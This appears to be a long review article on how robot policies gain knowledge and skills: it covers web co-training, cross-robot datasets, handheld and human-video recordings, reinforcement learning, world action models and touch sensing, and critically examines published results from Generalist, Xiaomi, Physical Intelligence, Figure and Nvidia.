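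| Test | Before fine-tuning | Actions and questions | Actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 82.7% | 81.2% | no valid text |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 82.9% | 82.3% | no valid text |
| ChartQA (charts) | 80.8% | 80.4% | no valid text |
| RoboTwin, changed scenes | not tested | 69.4% | 10.7% |

A difference of almost 59 points is far larger than the effects of co-training in most other experiments. The Toyota study, for example, found benefits on unseen tasks but none on familiar ones. NEO-VLA may be especially vulnerable to forgetting because the same network handles vision and language. The co-trained policy scored 75.8% in unchanged scenes, but Fan and colleagues don't give the actions-only policy's score in those scenes, so we can't tell whether it was bad at the tasks in general or only when the scenes changed.

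The RoboTwin result probably reflects robust vision more than knowledge of the world, since the tasks stay the same. On LIBERO-PRO, NEO-VLA still failed nearly every trial in which the task was different or objects had been moved. Co-training on pictures and text helps keep the network's knowledge intact, but it doesn't remove the correlations in robot data that make the instructions unnecessary.

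Co-training on robot and web data does not always prevent forgetting. π0.5 was trained this way, but when Hancock and colleagues tested it, it scored only 27% on AI2D and 10% on a test of reading text in images. Developers also have to find a good ratio of web data to robot data, which can take many expensive training runs.

*Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) proposes restoring lost language abilities without further training, by merging a trained VLA's weights with those of another model. This could recover knowledge that robot training had overwritten, but the merged policy would still have learned its movements, and any shortcuts, from the same demonstrations.

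## Where do new physical skills come from?

Robots have gained new physical skills, such as folding laundry, mainly from recordings of physical work and from practice. Preserving a vision-language model's knowledge helps a robot find the right cup, but it doesn't teach the robot movements that are missing from its training data. One company now has so many recordings of physical work that it trains its models with almost no web pretraining.

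### Skills recorded on other robots

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot. To make RT-2-X, they retrained RT-2 on an about equal mix of web data and the part of the collection that was ready at the time, which came from nine robot arms.

In tests, RT-2-X controlled the same Google robot as RT-2. The tasks involved objects and skills that were missing from that robot's demonstrations but present in Bridge, a dataset recorded with a different arm.

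| Model | Parameters | Robot data | New skills | New objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | 55 billion | Google robot only | 27.3% | 62% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | nine arms | 75.8% | 61% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | nine arms, without Bridge | 42.8% | 54% |
| RT-2-X, web-pretrained | 5 billion | nine arms | 48.7% | 47% |
| RT-2-X, from scratch | 5 billion | nine arms | 0% | 1% |

RT-2-X succeeded nearly three times as often as RT-2 on the new skills. About two thirds of this gain disappeared without Bridge, a dataset recorded on a different robot arm, so the Google robot had probably learned many of these skills from that arm's recordings. Web knowledge can't explain the gain, because both models had the same backbone. The extra robot data made no difference on new objects and surroundings, where RT-2 already benefited from web knowledge.

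The transfer worked even though O'Neill and colleagues did little to make the datasets compatible. Some datasets recorded positions and others velocities, so the same numbers could move two robots differently. The network presumably learned to tell from the picture which robot it was controlling.

Web pretraining still mattered a great deal. The last two rows compare the same network with and without it, and the network trained from scratch almost never succeeded. Continuing to train on web data mattered less. It lowered one of the 5-billion-parameter model's scores from 48.7% to 44.4% and raised the other from 47% to 52%, which is no clear gain. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear gain to the greater variety of their robot data.

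A small network could not make good use of data from so many robots. On familiar tasks with the Google robot, RT-1's success rate fell from 92% to 73% when it trained on data from all the arms, while the larger RT-2-X reached 91%.

### Half a million hours of handheld recordings

Teleoperation needs a robot for every operator. It is cheaper to give people only the gripper. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, describes how workers carry a gripper with a camera and use it for ordinary jobs in homes, warehouses and factories. Software then converts their movements into training data for robots.

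The company Generalist, two of whose founders had worked on RT-2, has used this approach on the largest scale. In November 2025, its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. Its successor, GEN-1, followed in April 2026 with over half a million hours. Generalist says it pretrained both models without robot data. It also considers handheld recordings faster and more fluid than teleoperation, in which operators cope with delays, poor views and no sense of touch.

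GEN-1 then needed about an hour of robot data for each task, from which it had to learn both the task and how to control the robot.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The first two columns show the effect of physical pretraining most clearly, because they compare versions of the same model. The later increase from 64% to 99% has several causes, since GEN-1 had more data and computing power but also learned by trial and error, received human guidance and used new methods for running the model. The averages match the results for the three tasks in the table, so they probably cover only those. Generalist acknowledges that not every task it attempted reached 99%.

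GEN-1 folded a box in about 12 seconds, compared with 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes, and could perform tasks faster than the people who demonstrated them.

Generalist describes GEN-1 as "trained from scratch". Its essay *beyond world models* (2026) specifies that about 99% of the parameters started from scratch and that the model is not a fine-tuned VLM, but it doesn't explain the other 1%. In a network of 10 billion parameters, that would be 100 million, nearly three times the size of RT-1 and enough for a pretrained image or text encoder, so some web knowledge may have entered through this part. If GEN-0 had a similar part, it was not much use by itself, since the model averaged only 19% without physical pretraining.

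These results are strong evidence that a robot can learn dexterous skills with little or no web pretraining if it has enough physical data. They also suggest that RT-2-X failed without web pretraining because it had too few recordings. Generalist calls vision-language training a "crutch" for the period when robot data is scarce.

However, folding boxes and packing phones don't require knowledge of celebrities or logos, so the tests don't show whether GEN-1 could follow the kinds of instructions that RT-2 learned to understand from the web. Generalist also didn't compare GEN-1 with a VLM trained on the same recordings, so web pretraining might have improved it further.

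All the figures for these models come from Generalist, which has not published enough detail for others to reproduce them. Xiaomi and Physical Intelligence also tested their own models, but they describe their methods much more fully.

### What the scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a formula for how a model's error falls as its data, size or computing power grows. Generalist reports one for the amount of pretraining data:

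L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here D is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining, and L is the model's error in predicting the next action on a set of tasks after further training on those tasks. Generalist fits the constants D_c and α to its measurements.

Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^(−α). Halving the error would therefore take about ten times as much data if α were 0.3, and about a thousand times as much if α were 0.1.

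The company Generalist measured how the amount of pretraining data affects error by pretraining models on different amounts and then training each of them on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining reduced the error on all 16. Generalist uses the resulting formula to estimate, for example, how accurately a model would predict the movements for sorting, buttoning and hanging clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

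The formula predicts how closely a model matches recorded movements, not how often a robot succeeds. It also can't hold forever, because it implies that the error eventually approaches zero. Even a perfect model would make some errors, since operators sometimes move differently in the same situation. In blind tests on real robots, Generalist found that more pretraining raised success rates, but the formula doesn't predict by how much.

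More data helped only if the model was large enough. Models with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with 6 and 7 billion continued to benefit. Generalist also concludes that data quality and diversity matter more than volume. Its published comparison of eight pretraining datasets only modestly supports this, since the prediction errors within each group of tasks differ by less than 5%.

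### The same VLM with more physical data

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which every policy started from the same type of VLM, Qwen3-VL. Xiaomi collected over 100,000 hours of recordings with handheld grippers. Another VLM took about two weeks to describe what changed in each short segment, so web knowledge helped to label the physical data as well as to initialise the model.

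After this pretraining, the policies learned from robot recordings with ordinary instructions. Xiaomi expressed arm movements relative to the gripper's current position, so "forward" meant the same thing for a handheld gripper and a robot.

The scaling experiment used only about 20,000 hours of the handheld data. Xiaomi gave all the policies the same robot training and tested them with unfamiliar objects and surroundings on four familiar tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa.

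| Handheld data | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 69% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The policy trained without handheld data had the same web knowledge as the others, but it never succeeded at storing shoes. With 20,000 hours of handheld data, success on that task rose to 75%. Since the vision-language model and the robot training stayed the same, this improvement came from the additional physical data.

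The failure rates in the last three rows are 47%, 31% and 25%. They fall by about a fifth with each doubling of the data, which fits a scaling law with α near 0.3. If that trend continued, 95% success would require about 200 times as much data, or 4 million hours. Three points are too few for a reliable forecast, and the shoe results are consistent with only 12 trials per policy. Still, more recordings alone may be a slow way to make robots reliable.

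A larger model also helped, though with diminishing returns. Average success was 61% with 2.6 billion parameters, 75% with 5.1 billion and 79% with 10.5 billion.

Xiaomi also trained its full model on four new tasks, including loading a washing machine and refilling a printer, using an average of nine hours of data per task. The model succeeded in 75% of 40 trials, while π0.5 succeeded in 40% after training on the same data. Much of this gap probably comes from Xiaomi's physical pretraining, but the two models also differ in design and in how the team fine-tuned them.

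### Learning by trial and error

Practising a task can make a robot reliable with much less data. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries the task repeatedly and learns which of its own movements work well, so it can become faster and more reliable than a robot that only imitates people.

*π*0.6* describes one way to do this with a large VLA. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network, called the value function, learns to estimate from the camera images how many steps the robot still needs. Its output V is the negative of that number, with a large penalty for expected failure. The advantage A then measures how much better or worse than expected the next N steps turned out:

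A = −N + V(after) − V(before)

Suppose a robot folding a shirt needs an estimated 300 more steps. If the estimate is 230 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original estimate. If the shirt slips and the estimate is still 290 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −40.

The software labels movements as "positive" when their advantage exceeds a threshold, and as "negative" otherwise. The policy trains on both, with their labels. When the robot is working, its input always specifies positive movements, much as π0.7's input always specifies the highest quality.

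The method more than doubled the number of successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and it roughly halved the failure rate. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots collected 300 attempts in each round without human corrections, and the success rate passed 90% after one round. In another test, the original policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the new policy succeeded 97% of the time. Each attempt was limited to 200 seconds, so the two rounds took at most about 67 hours of robot time.

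Reinforcement learning improved skills that the robot had first learned from demonstrations, because the robot mostly tried variations of what it already did. A policy that never comes close to folding a towel, for example, would have few successes to learn from. People still had to judge the robot's attempts and reset the scene, and on some tasks they also corrected mistakes.

### New tasks from a few hours of data

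Developers usually choose the tasks they test their models on, which can make a model look more general than it is. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports results on tasks from an outside challenge, Benjie Holson's proposed "Robot Olympics" of everyday jobs such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich.

Physical Intelligence fine-tuned a model based on π0.6 with under nine hours of data for most tasks, including about eight hours for turning a sock inside out. The resulting policies averaged 52% success and 72% progress. A standard vision-language model fine-tuned without robot pretraining solved none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress.

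A few hours of data were enough only for a model that already had physical experience. Physical Intelligence attributes this to the web's lack of information about physical skills.

Another possible reason is that π0.6 had already learned to produce robot commands, while the VLM had not. But GEN-0 also improved greatly with pretraining that contained no robot data, so familiarity with robot commands is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

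Two of the hardest tasks were impossible for mechanical reasons that more data would not have fixed. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

### One demonstration

In August 2026, Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* introduced a model that can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Someone performs the task with handheld grippers, and the software places the recording in the model's input, which holds 30 seconds of images and movements. The robot starts immediately, without any change to the model's weights. A language model can similarly pick up a task from an example in its prompt.

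The average success rate was 59% across ten short tasks, such as opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. It rose to 83% after ten training steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. (Generalist also mentions rates of 45% and 65%, but these are GPT-3's results on language tasks with one example and with about 100.)

The model must have learned most of the necessary skill in pretraining. As Li points out, a few seconds of demonstration can show a robot what to do but can't teach it how to grasp and control objects. Generalist compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model has almost learned. Even the ten training steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%.

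It is less clear how new the tasks were. According to Li, Nvidia's Jim Fan warned that the method's success depends on how far a task is from the pretraining data. Generalist did not design the pretraining data around the test tasks, but recordings of everyday work probably include many zips and jars.

Generalist gives no success rates for the same scenes without a demonstration, or with a demonstration of a different task. These would be a useful comparison because a robot facing a closed jar might open it in either case, just as policies on LIBERO repeated familiar movements regardless of the instruction.

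Some evidence suggests that GEN-1.5 can do more than repeat familiar movements. Generalist trained it for a few steps on demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. When given a banana instead, the robot swept with the banana. When given a dustpan, it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of about 1.9 million pretraining scenes and found no dustpan used this way. This looks like a new combination of known movements, but Generalist chose the example and gave no success rate.

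### How large is the data gap?

Goldberg compares 100,000 years of VLM data with one year of robot data and concludes that robots can't repeat the success of language models soon. In an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he adds that eight hours of teleoperation produce only eight hours of data.

Goldberg doubts that other sources can close the gap quickly. Simulation works well for walking and backflips, but less well for handling objects, which depends on small details of contact and friction. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Internet videos are plentiful, but it is hard to recover precise movements from them.

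He therefore recommends combining machine learning with conventional engineering. Robots could then become useful enough to be sold, and they could collect data while they work, as Waymo's taxis and Ambi's parcel sorters do. In September 2025, he did not expect humanoid robots to live up to their promise even within ten years.

His list of data sources omits handheld grippers, which have quickly increased the amount of data available. Eight months after his article, Generalist had 57 years of recordings. Collecting them still took a lot of work. Li quotes an estimate that another company would need about 1,000 people for most of a year to collect just the 270,000 hours behind GEN-0.

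Even so, 57 years of data is less than 0.1% of 100,000 years. At the 10,000 hours a week that Generalist was collecting in late 2025, collecting the rest would take about 1,700 years. The results therefore answer Goldberg only if robots need much less data than language models. GEN-1's 99% success on simple tasks suggests that they may, at least for such tasks. Goldberg expects the opposite because he considers robot control more complex than language.

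The size of the gap also depends on how it is measured. In an interview quoted in Wing's *The Data Pyramid in Robotics*, Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence said his company's data was only 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train multimodal models. π0 reportedly learned from about 10,000 hours of data, so matching those datasets would take 100,000 to 1 million hours. Generalist's collection is already within this range. However, Wing also notes that robot data can contain little information for its size, since many frames may show only a gripper slowly approaching a cup.

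Goldberg's forecast was about general-purpose robots, and none of these systems is one yet. GEN-1 needed new robot data for every task, and GEN-1.5 failed about 40% of the time on short tasks after one demonstration. Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, so he disagrees with companies like Generalist mainly about how soon that will happen.

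## Can video supply what text and pictures lack?

A video of someone tying a shoelace shows how each finger moves and how the lace bends, details that a caption might leave out. Some robot policies now learn directly from recordings of people's hands, while others start from a network that predicts how a scene will look a moment later. Both methods have helped robots handle new homes, objects and tasks. There is much less evidence that video teaches fine finger control, partly because a camera doesn't record force or touch.

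### What a camera leaves out

Suppose a person lifts an apple between two fingers. Friction has to support the apple's weight, so each finger must press with a force of at least

N = mg / 2μ

where m is the apple's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 200-gram apple and a μ of 0.5, this is about 2 newtons. A grip of 3 newtons and a grip of 10 would look almost the same on video. If the apple is wet, μ is lower and the fingers have to press harder, but the picture hardly changes.

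Video also lacks the commands that a robot needs. *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026) lists joint torques (turning forces), touch and the motor limits of a particular wrist or gripper among the missing information. As Goldberg pointed out, it is also hard to recover precise hand movements from ordinary internet video.

Researchers therefore prefer first-person recordings in which software tracks the head and hands. In November 2026, Nvidia released 100,000 hours of such recordings from an internal collection of a million hours. Tracking turns a video into a series of hand positions, which engineers can convert into target positions for a robot's gripper, but it doesn't recover how hard the fingers pressed.

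### Human hands as another embodiment

Robots can learn from recordings of other robots, so they might also learn from recordings of people if training treats the human body as another embodiment. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested this with π0.5 at Physical Intelligence in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

People wore a camera on the head and one on each wrist, and repeated each task as a teleoperator would. Software located 17 points on their hands in three dimensions. It used these points to compute how each hand moved relative to its current position, which is also how the team expressed the robot's movements. Estimating how far a hand was open was too hard, so the policy learned from robot data alone when to open and close the gripper.

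The team recorded 14 hours of human video for four tasks. The robot data covered similar tasks, but one element of each test appeared only in the human video. Further training used equal shares of human and robot data.

| Task | Shown only in the human video | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | the test home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | the test home | 25% | 50% |
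| Clearing a table | new objects, such as kitchen tools | 53% | 63% |
| Packing eggs | sorting them by colour | 57% | 78% |

The first two scores are success rates, and the others count correctly placed objects. The plain average rises from 42% to 66%, an increase of a little over half, though Kareer and colleagues describe the improvement as nearly a doubling.

The robot could already pick up eggs and put them in cartons. Without the human video, it placed them at random, so with two cartons about half would end up in the right one by chance. With the video, it learned a sorting rule and where to move its arm, but it didn't need to learn a new way to grip an egg.

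The benefit also depended on what the policy had already learned from robot data. The team repeated the experiment with six starting points, from a VLM with no robot pretraining to a model pretrained on π0.5's full mixture of data from many robots. Human video didn't help the plain VLM or a policy pretrained on a quarter of the variety of scenes and tasks. The gains became substantial at three quarters of the variety and were largest with the full mixture. On the dresser task, human video gave no benefit to policies pretrained on up to half the variety, and may have done some harm.

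More varied robot pretraining made the policy better at learning from people how to sort eggs. It did not teach sorting by itself, since no robot data showed it. Kareer and colleagues found a possible reason for the improvement in the network's features. With little robot pretraining, human and robot recordings produced clearly separate features, but with more varied pretraining the features overlapped. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a network has to be trained on data from many bodies before it can ignore the differences between them.

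On the egg and dresser tasks, human video was about as useful as a similar amount of data from the robot itself. On the table-clearing task, the robot's own data was clearly better than human video. For that task, 400 demonstrations from a different robot arm helped about as much as human video.

The team also checked whether the robot had learned only what to do from human video, and not how to move. They used the video to train only the part that chooses subtasks, or only the part that carries them out. Neither worked as well as using it to train both. When only the part that chooses subtasks had learned from the video, the robot misunderstood "pick up the spice bottle" and picked up bottles that were already on the tray. When only the part that carries them out had, the robot kept receiving that instruction long after it had picked up the bottle.

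### Thirty unfamiliar homes

The humanoid robot company Figure has tested human video on a much larger scale. In September 2026, its chief executive, Brett Adcock (2026), announced that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to test its Helix 2.5 model without new training. Figure's own account is *Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization*.

腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* describes three tasks for Figure's robot: putting 13 to 15 toys into a basket, making a bed, and folding a towel and placing it in a basket. The robot got no credit for partial success, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%) in a blind evaluation.

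A second policy with the same design and task data, but no pretraining on human behaviour, succeeded in 9% of trials. Figure describes the tests as zero-shot because the homes and objects were new, though the robot had already learned all three tasks from data recorded elsewhere.

The human data came from Index rather than the web. Index is a collection of first-person videos that people record for Figure through a phone app. According to 智东西's *Figure正式发布Index* (2026), users film themselves doing housework or their jobs, or hire someone to do chores and record the work. By late August 2026, Index held over 16 million clips from 108 countries, and Figure had paid contributors $15 million. Figure had first tried buying data but found that suppliers could not provide enough variety or quality.

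None of the three test tasks made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, which limits how far Helix 2.5 could have specialised in them. But if Figure used 16 million clips, 1.9% would still be about 300,000 clips of one task.

Helix 2.5 started from random weights and pretrained only on Index, whereas the earlier Helix 02 started from a VLM. A VLM's web knowledge therefore did not contribute to the increase from 9% to 56%. As in the RT-2 experiments, though, the baseline is weak because it had no pretraining. A policy that started from a VLM and learned from the same task data would be a more informative comparison.

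Figure's closest comparison is with Helix 02. With half as much task data, Helix 2.5 did as well in the 30 new homes as Helix 02 did at a single site where Figure had collected data for it. This suggests that recordings of people can more than replace what Helix 02 got from its VLM, at least for housework with simple instructions, though the two models may also differ in other ways.

Other companies are also paying for such recordings. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a start-up that hires gig workers to film physical work and has three leading AI laboratories as customers. The Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 10 million hours in two years with up to 600,000 people, according to *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026). Like GEN-1's handheld recordings, this is much cheaper than teleoperation, but it is new physical data rather than knowledge that was already on the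 internet.

### Predicting a picture, then a movement

World action models make more direct use of web video. Developers usually start with a video generator, a network trained on internet video to turn a picture into a short clip that continues from it. They then train it on robot recordings so that it outputs movements as well as pictures.

Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) introduced DreamZero, a world action model with 14 billion parameters, in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*. They argue that because VLMs learn from still pictures, they represent what a task means but not how its movements should unfold. For example, a policy built on a VLM can move a can to a picture of Taylor Swift, but it can't untie a shoelace if its robot data doesn't cover that skill.

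If o′ stands for the future camera images and q for the robot's joint positions, the model's output has the probability

π(o′, a | o, l, q) = π(o′ | o, l, q) · π(a | o, o′, q)

The first factor predicts what the cameras will see as the robot carries out the instruction l. The second, known as inverse dynamics, gives the movements a that would lead from the current images to the predicted ones. Web video can help with the first factor because learning to predict images requires no record of commands, although the model must still learn what its own robot looks like. Learning the robot's commands requires robot data.

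Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Native Video-Action Pretraining for Generalizable Robot Control*, describe this process in detail for LingBot-VA 2.0, a model from the company Robbyant. In the apple task, it would work roughly as follows:

1. An encoder compresses the camera images into lists of numbers that describe small patches of the scene.
2. The video part of the network starts from random noise and refines it into a prediction of the next images, in the same compressed form. They might show the gripper a few centimetres closer to the apple.
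3. The action part uses flow matching to produce a chunk of movements that would bring about this change.
4. The robot carries out the chunk. Meanwhile, the model predicts the result and prepares the next chunk.
5. When the real images arrive, they replace the predicted ones in the model's memory.

The last step keeps the model in touch with reality. If the apple slipped and the model continued from its own predictions, it might go on moving an empty gripper towards the cup. (The generated pictures that guide π0.7, by contrast, come from a separate network.)

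Predicting video takes a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues had to make DreamZero 38 times faster before it could produce about seven action chunks a second. LingBot-VA 2.0 has about 15 billion parameters but uses only 2.5 billion of them for each token.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted web video to teach their model something about actions. They trained a small network to compress the change between two successive images, z and z′, into a short list of numbers ℓ, and another to reconstruct the second image from the first:

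ℓ = q(z, z′) and z′ ≈ f(z, ℓ)

Here q and f are the two networks. Because ℓ is too short to hold a whole picture, it has to encode what changed, such as an apple moving to the left. It can therefore replace the action in videos without commands. But it can encode only visible changes, so, like the video itself, it doesn't capture grip force.

### Results from three world action models

In tests on real robots, DreamZero made more than twice as much average progress as leading VLAs on new tasks and in new surroundings. The tests included verbs and motions missing from DreamZero's training data, where RT-2 had failed. DreamZero learned from only about 500 hours of real robot recordings. Varied recordings worked better than the same number of hours of repeated tasks.

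The model could also learn from video that included no motor commands. After 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, its performance on unseen tasks improved by over 42% in relative terms. This fits the idea that the model can learn how a task should look separately from how to move its own arm. With 30 minutes of unscripted "play" data from a new robot, it could also control that robot.

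DreamZero's advantage over the VLAs was smaller after the models had trained on specific tasks, averaging 10% in task progress in new surroundings. Size may explain part of this lead, since π0.5 has only about a quarter as many parameters as DreamZero, and Ye and colleagues found that larger video models produced better movements.

LingBot-VA 2.0 learned about appearance and motion from web images and videos, then trained on thousands of hours each of robot recordings and first-person human video. Unlike Kareer and colleagues, its developers estimated how far each hand was open by measuring the gap between the thumb and the other fingers. After 20 demonstrations of each task, it did better overall than π0.5 on four real-world tasks, such as putting pens in a cup.

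Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, is also a world action model. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) reports that it completed 40 of 50 tasks at least once without demonstrations of those tasks. This is a lenient standard, since a robot that succeeded in 15% of its attempts would have an 80% chance of completing a task at least once in ten tries. The average success rates, 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five, are easier to interpret.

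GR00T 2's training data included the 100,000 hours of human video that Nvidia released. 易 puts the total at over 400,000 hours of human video and reports that this video helped raise progress on 72 tasks from 50% to 70%. GR00T 2 therefore combines web video, purpose-made human video and robot data, and its success rates don't show how much each contributed.

### Video models and VLMs with the same robot data

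*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the fairest comparison so far between the two kinds of policy. One started from a VLM with 4 billion parameters, and the other from a video generator with 14 billion. Both were trained on the same 350 hours of real and simulated robot recordings and on varying amounts of first-person human video, up to about 1,850 hours, and both predicted movements in the same format.

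After further training on demonstrations of 24 simulated household tasks, each policy had 240 trials.

| Policy | With 1% of the human video | With all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Built on the VLM | 38.3% (92 trials) | 43.8% (105 trials) |
| Built on the video generator | 39.6% (95 trials) | 45.4% (109 trials) |

The video-based policy led by only three or four trials, which could easily be chance. More human video seems to have helped both policies, but their gains of 13 and 14 trials are also within the margin of error. There is better evidence in their predictions of how a robot's wrist would move, where errors fell by 10% to 20% with all the human video instead of 1%.

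Yuan and colleagues conclude that VLM-based policies gain more from additional human video than video-based policies do. This is true of the wrist errors, but the success rates rose by about the same amount for both. When they replaced the video generator with a smaller 5-billion-parameter one, extra human video no longer reliably helped, while an 8-billion-parameter VLM improved about as much as the 4-billion-parameter one. The video-based policy might therefore have lost its small lead if the two models had been the same size.

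Zhang and colleagues found a larger gap on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots on which NEO-VLA was also tested. All the policies trained on the same 27,500 task demonstrations, mostly from heavily randomized scenes. LingBot-VA 2.0 succeeded in 93.6% of trials on average and π0.5 in 79.8%. The two models had different pretraining, so the 14-point gap can't be credited to video prediction alone.

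These results may be compatible with DreamZero's much larger lead. Yuan and colleagues tested robots on tasks they had been trained on with demonstrations, where a video model's knowledge of how other movements look is less needed. DreamZero's lead was largest on movements without demonstrations. Testing such movements with equal robot data and equally large networks would help settle the question.

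### Does dexterity require touch?

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are collecting the wrong data. Human hands have about 17,000 touch receptors, and someone with numbed fingertips takes several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they can still see normally. Brooks also argued that machine learning succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to capture and represent those signals. No comparable methods exist for touch, so he thinks more video won't produce dexterous hands.

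The experiments by Yuan and colleagues offer some support. More human video made predictions of wrist position more accurate but did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or fingertip positions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a tiny error can change which part of a finger touches an object, and that human and robot hands need different adjustments to keep hold of it. But they also point to hand-tracking errors, which hide small finger movements more than large wrist movements. Better tracking might therefore help even without touch data.

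Figure's experience also suggests that touch matters. *Introducing Helix 02* credits fingertip sensors and palm cameras with letting Figure's robot pick out single pills and push precise amounts from a syringe. Since the robot gained both at once, it's unclear how much the touch sensors contributed. The jobs in the 30 homes involved toys, bedding and towels, which need much less precise handling than pills.

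The best evidence against Brooks is that robots already do fairly dexterous work without touch sensors. π0 folds laundry using only camera images and joint positions. Teleoperators often feel nothing through the controls, yet they can demonstrate such tasks, so touch can't be essential for any task they can do by sight. Joint positions may also give a policy indirect information about contact, because a gripper that closes on an apple stops earlier than an empty one.

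But this evidence covers only tasks that people can demonstrate in this way. We can infer little from it about finding a key in a pocket, where a camera captures almost nothing, or about tightening a grip before a wet glass slips. Brooks's argument is more convincing for those tasks than for laundry. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without touch data, then compare the two versions on tasks where the view is blocked or the right force varies.

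Researchers have begun to record touch along with video. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) presents 100 hours of first-person video of people at work, with measurements of touch and of body and finger movements. Nvidia has released a thousand times as much human video. Ye and colleagues suggest that future world action models could predict touch or force as well as pictures, but these models would need recordings of both to learn from.

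## How well do robots do tasks they were never trained on?

π0.7, a model Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2026, has the most thoroughly documented results on new tasks. It often succeeded in over 90% of trials on tasks from its training data, and usually in 60% to 80% on tasks the team believed to be new, or new to a particular robot. Much of its ability to do new tasks comes from varied robot data. Web knowledge probably contributed too, but nobody has measured how much.

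A test can be new to a robot in its setting, hardware, instructions or task. Figure's Helix 2.5 worked in 30 unfamiliar homes, but it had learned all of its tasks elsewhere. Ai and colleagues also tested π0.7 on unfamiliar robots, on instructions that contradicted its training data, and on tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations.

### Labels and pictures in the prompt

π0.7's labels for speed, quality and mistakes let it learn from recordings of earlier policies at work, as well as from demonstrations, web data and videos of people. In one example, the prompt for peeling vegetables specifies the subtask "pick up the peeler", a length of 8,000 time steps, a quality of 5 and no mistakes. At 50 steps a second, 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. When the robot is working, the team requests a length shorter than about 85% of the recordings of that task.

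To test the labels, the team ranked its recordings of laundry folding by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as the team added worse recordings, while those trained without labels sometimes got worse.

Training leaves out all the labels in 15% of examples, so the model can also predict movements without them. Software can then exaggerate the difference that the labels make. In terms of the velocities used in flow matching, the rule is

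v = v₁ + β(v₁ − v₀)

where v₁ is the prediction with labels and v₀ is the prediction without them. The team used values of β from 1.3 to 2.2 on dexterous tasks. If the labels raise a predicted velocity from 5 to 6 and β is 2, the software uses 6 + 2 × 1 = 8. The robot then moves even more like the fast, careful recordings than the labels alone would make it.

The prompt can also include images of what the cameras should show at the end of the current subtask. The model that generates them started as BAGEL, a model trained on web data to generate and edit images. Ai and colleagues trained it further on robot recordings and first-person videos of people. Each example paired the images from one moment in a recording and a description of the current subtask with the images from the end of that subtask, which the model was trained to generate. The training data also included public image-editing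 and video datasets, to preserve what BAGEL had already learned.

π0.7 itself had to learn to act on such pictures. During training, some came from later in the same recording and others from the image model, so that π0.7 would get used to the image model's errors. Finding the movement that leads from one picture to another is the inverse dynamics problem that world action models also solve. π0.7 learned much faster with the pictures than without them, so the team put them in only a quarter of the training examples.

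### Folding shirts with unfamiliar arms

Ai and colleagues tested whether π0.7 could fold shirts with a pair of UR5e industrial arms. The model had trained on recordings of these arms doing other tasks, such as putting a pouch in a backpack, but none of its folding data came from them. Most of the folding data came from a robot with two small, light arms. The UR5e arms are longer and much heavier, and they stand at the sides of the table.

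The team compared π0.7 with ten of the team's most experienced teleoperators at folding a shirt with the UR5e arms. The operators had an average of 375 hours of practice and knew the smaller robot well, but they had never done this task with the UR5e arms. Each made three attempts without a warm-up. The operators succeeded 80.6% of the time and averaged 90.9% progress, while π0.7, guided by generated pictures, succeeded 80% of the time and averaged 85.6% progress.

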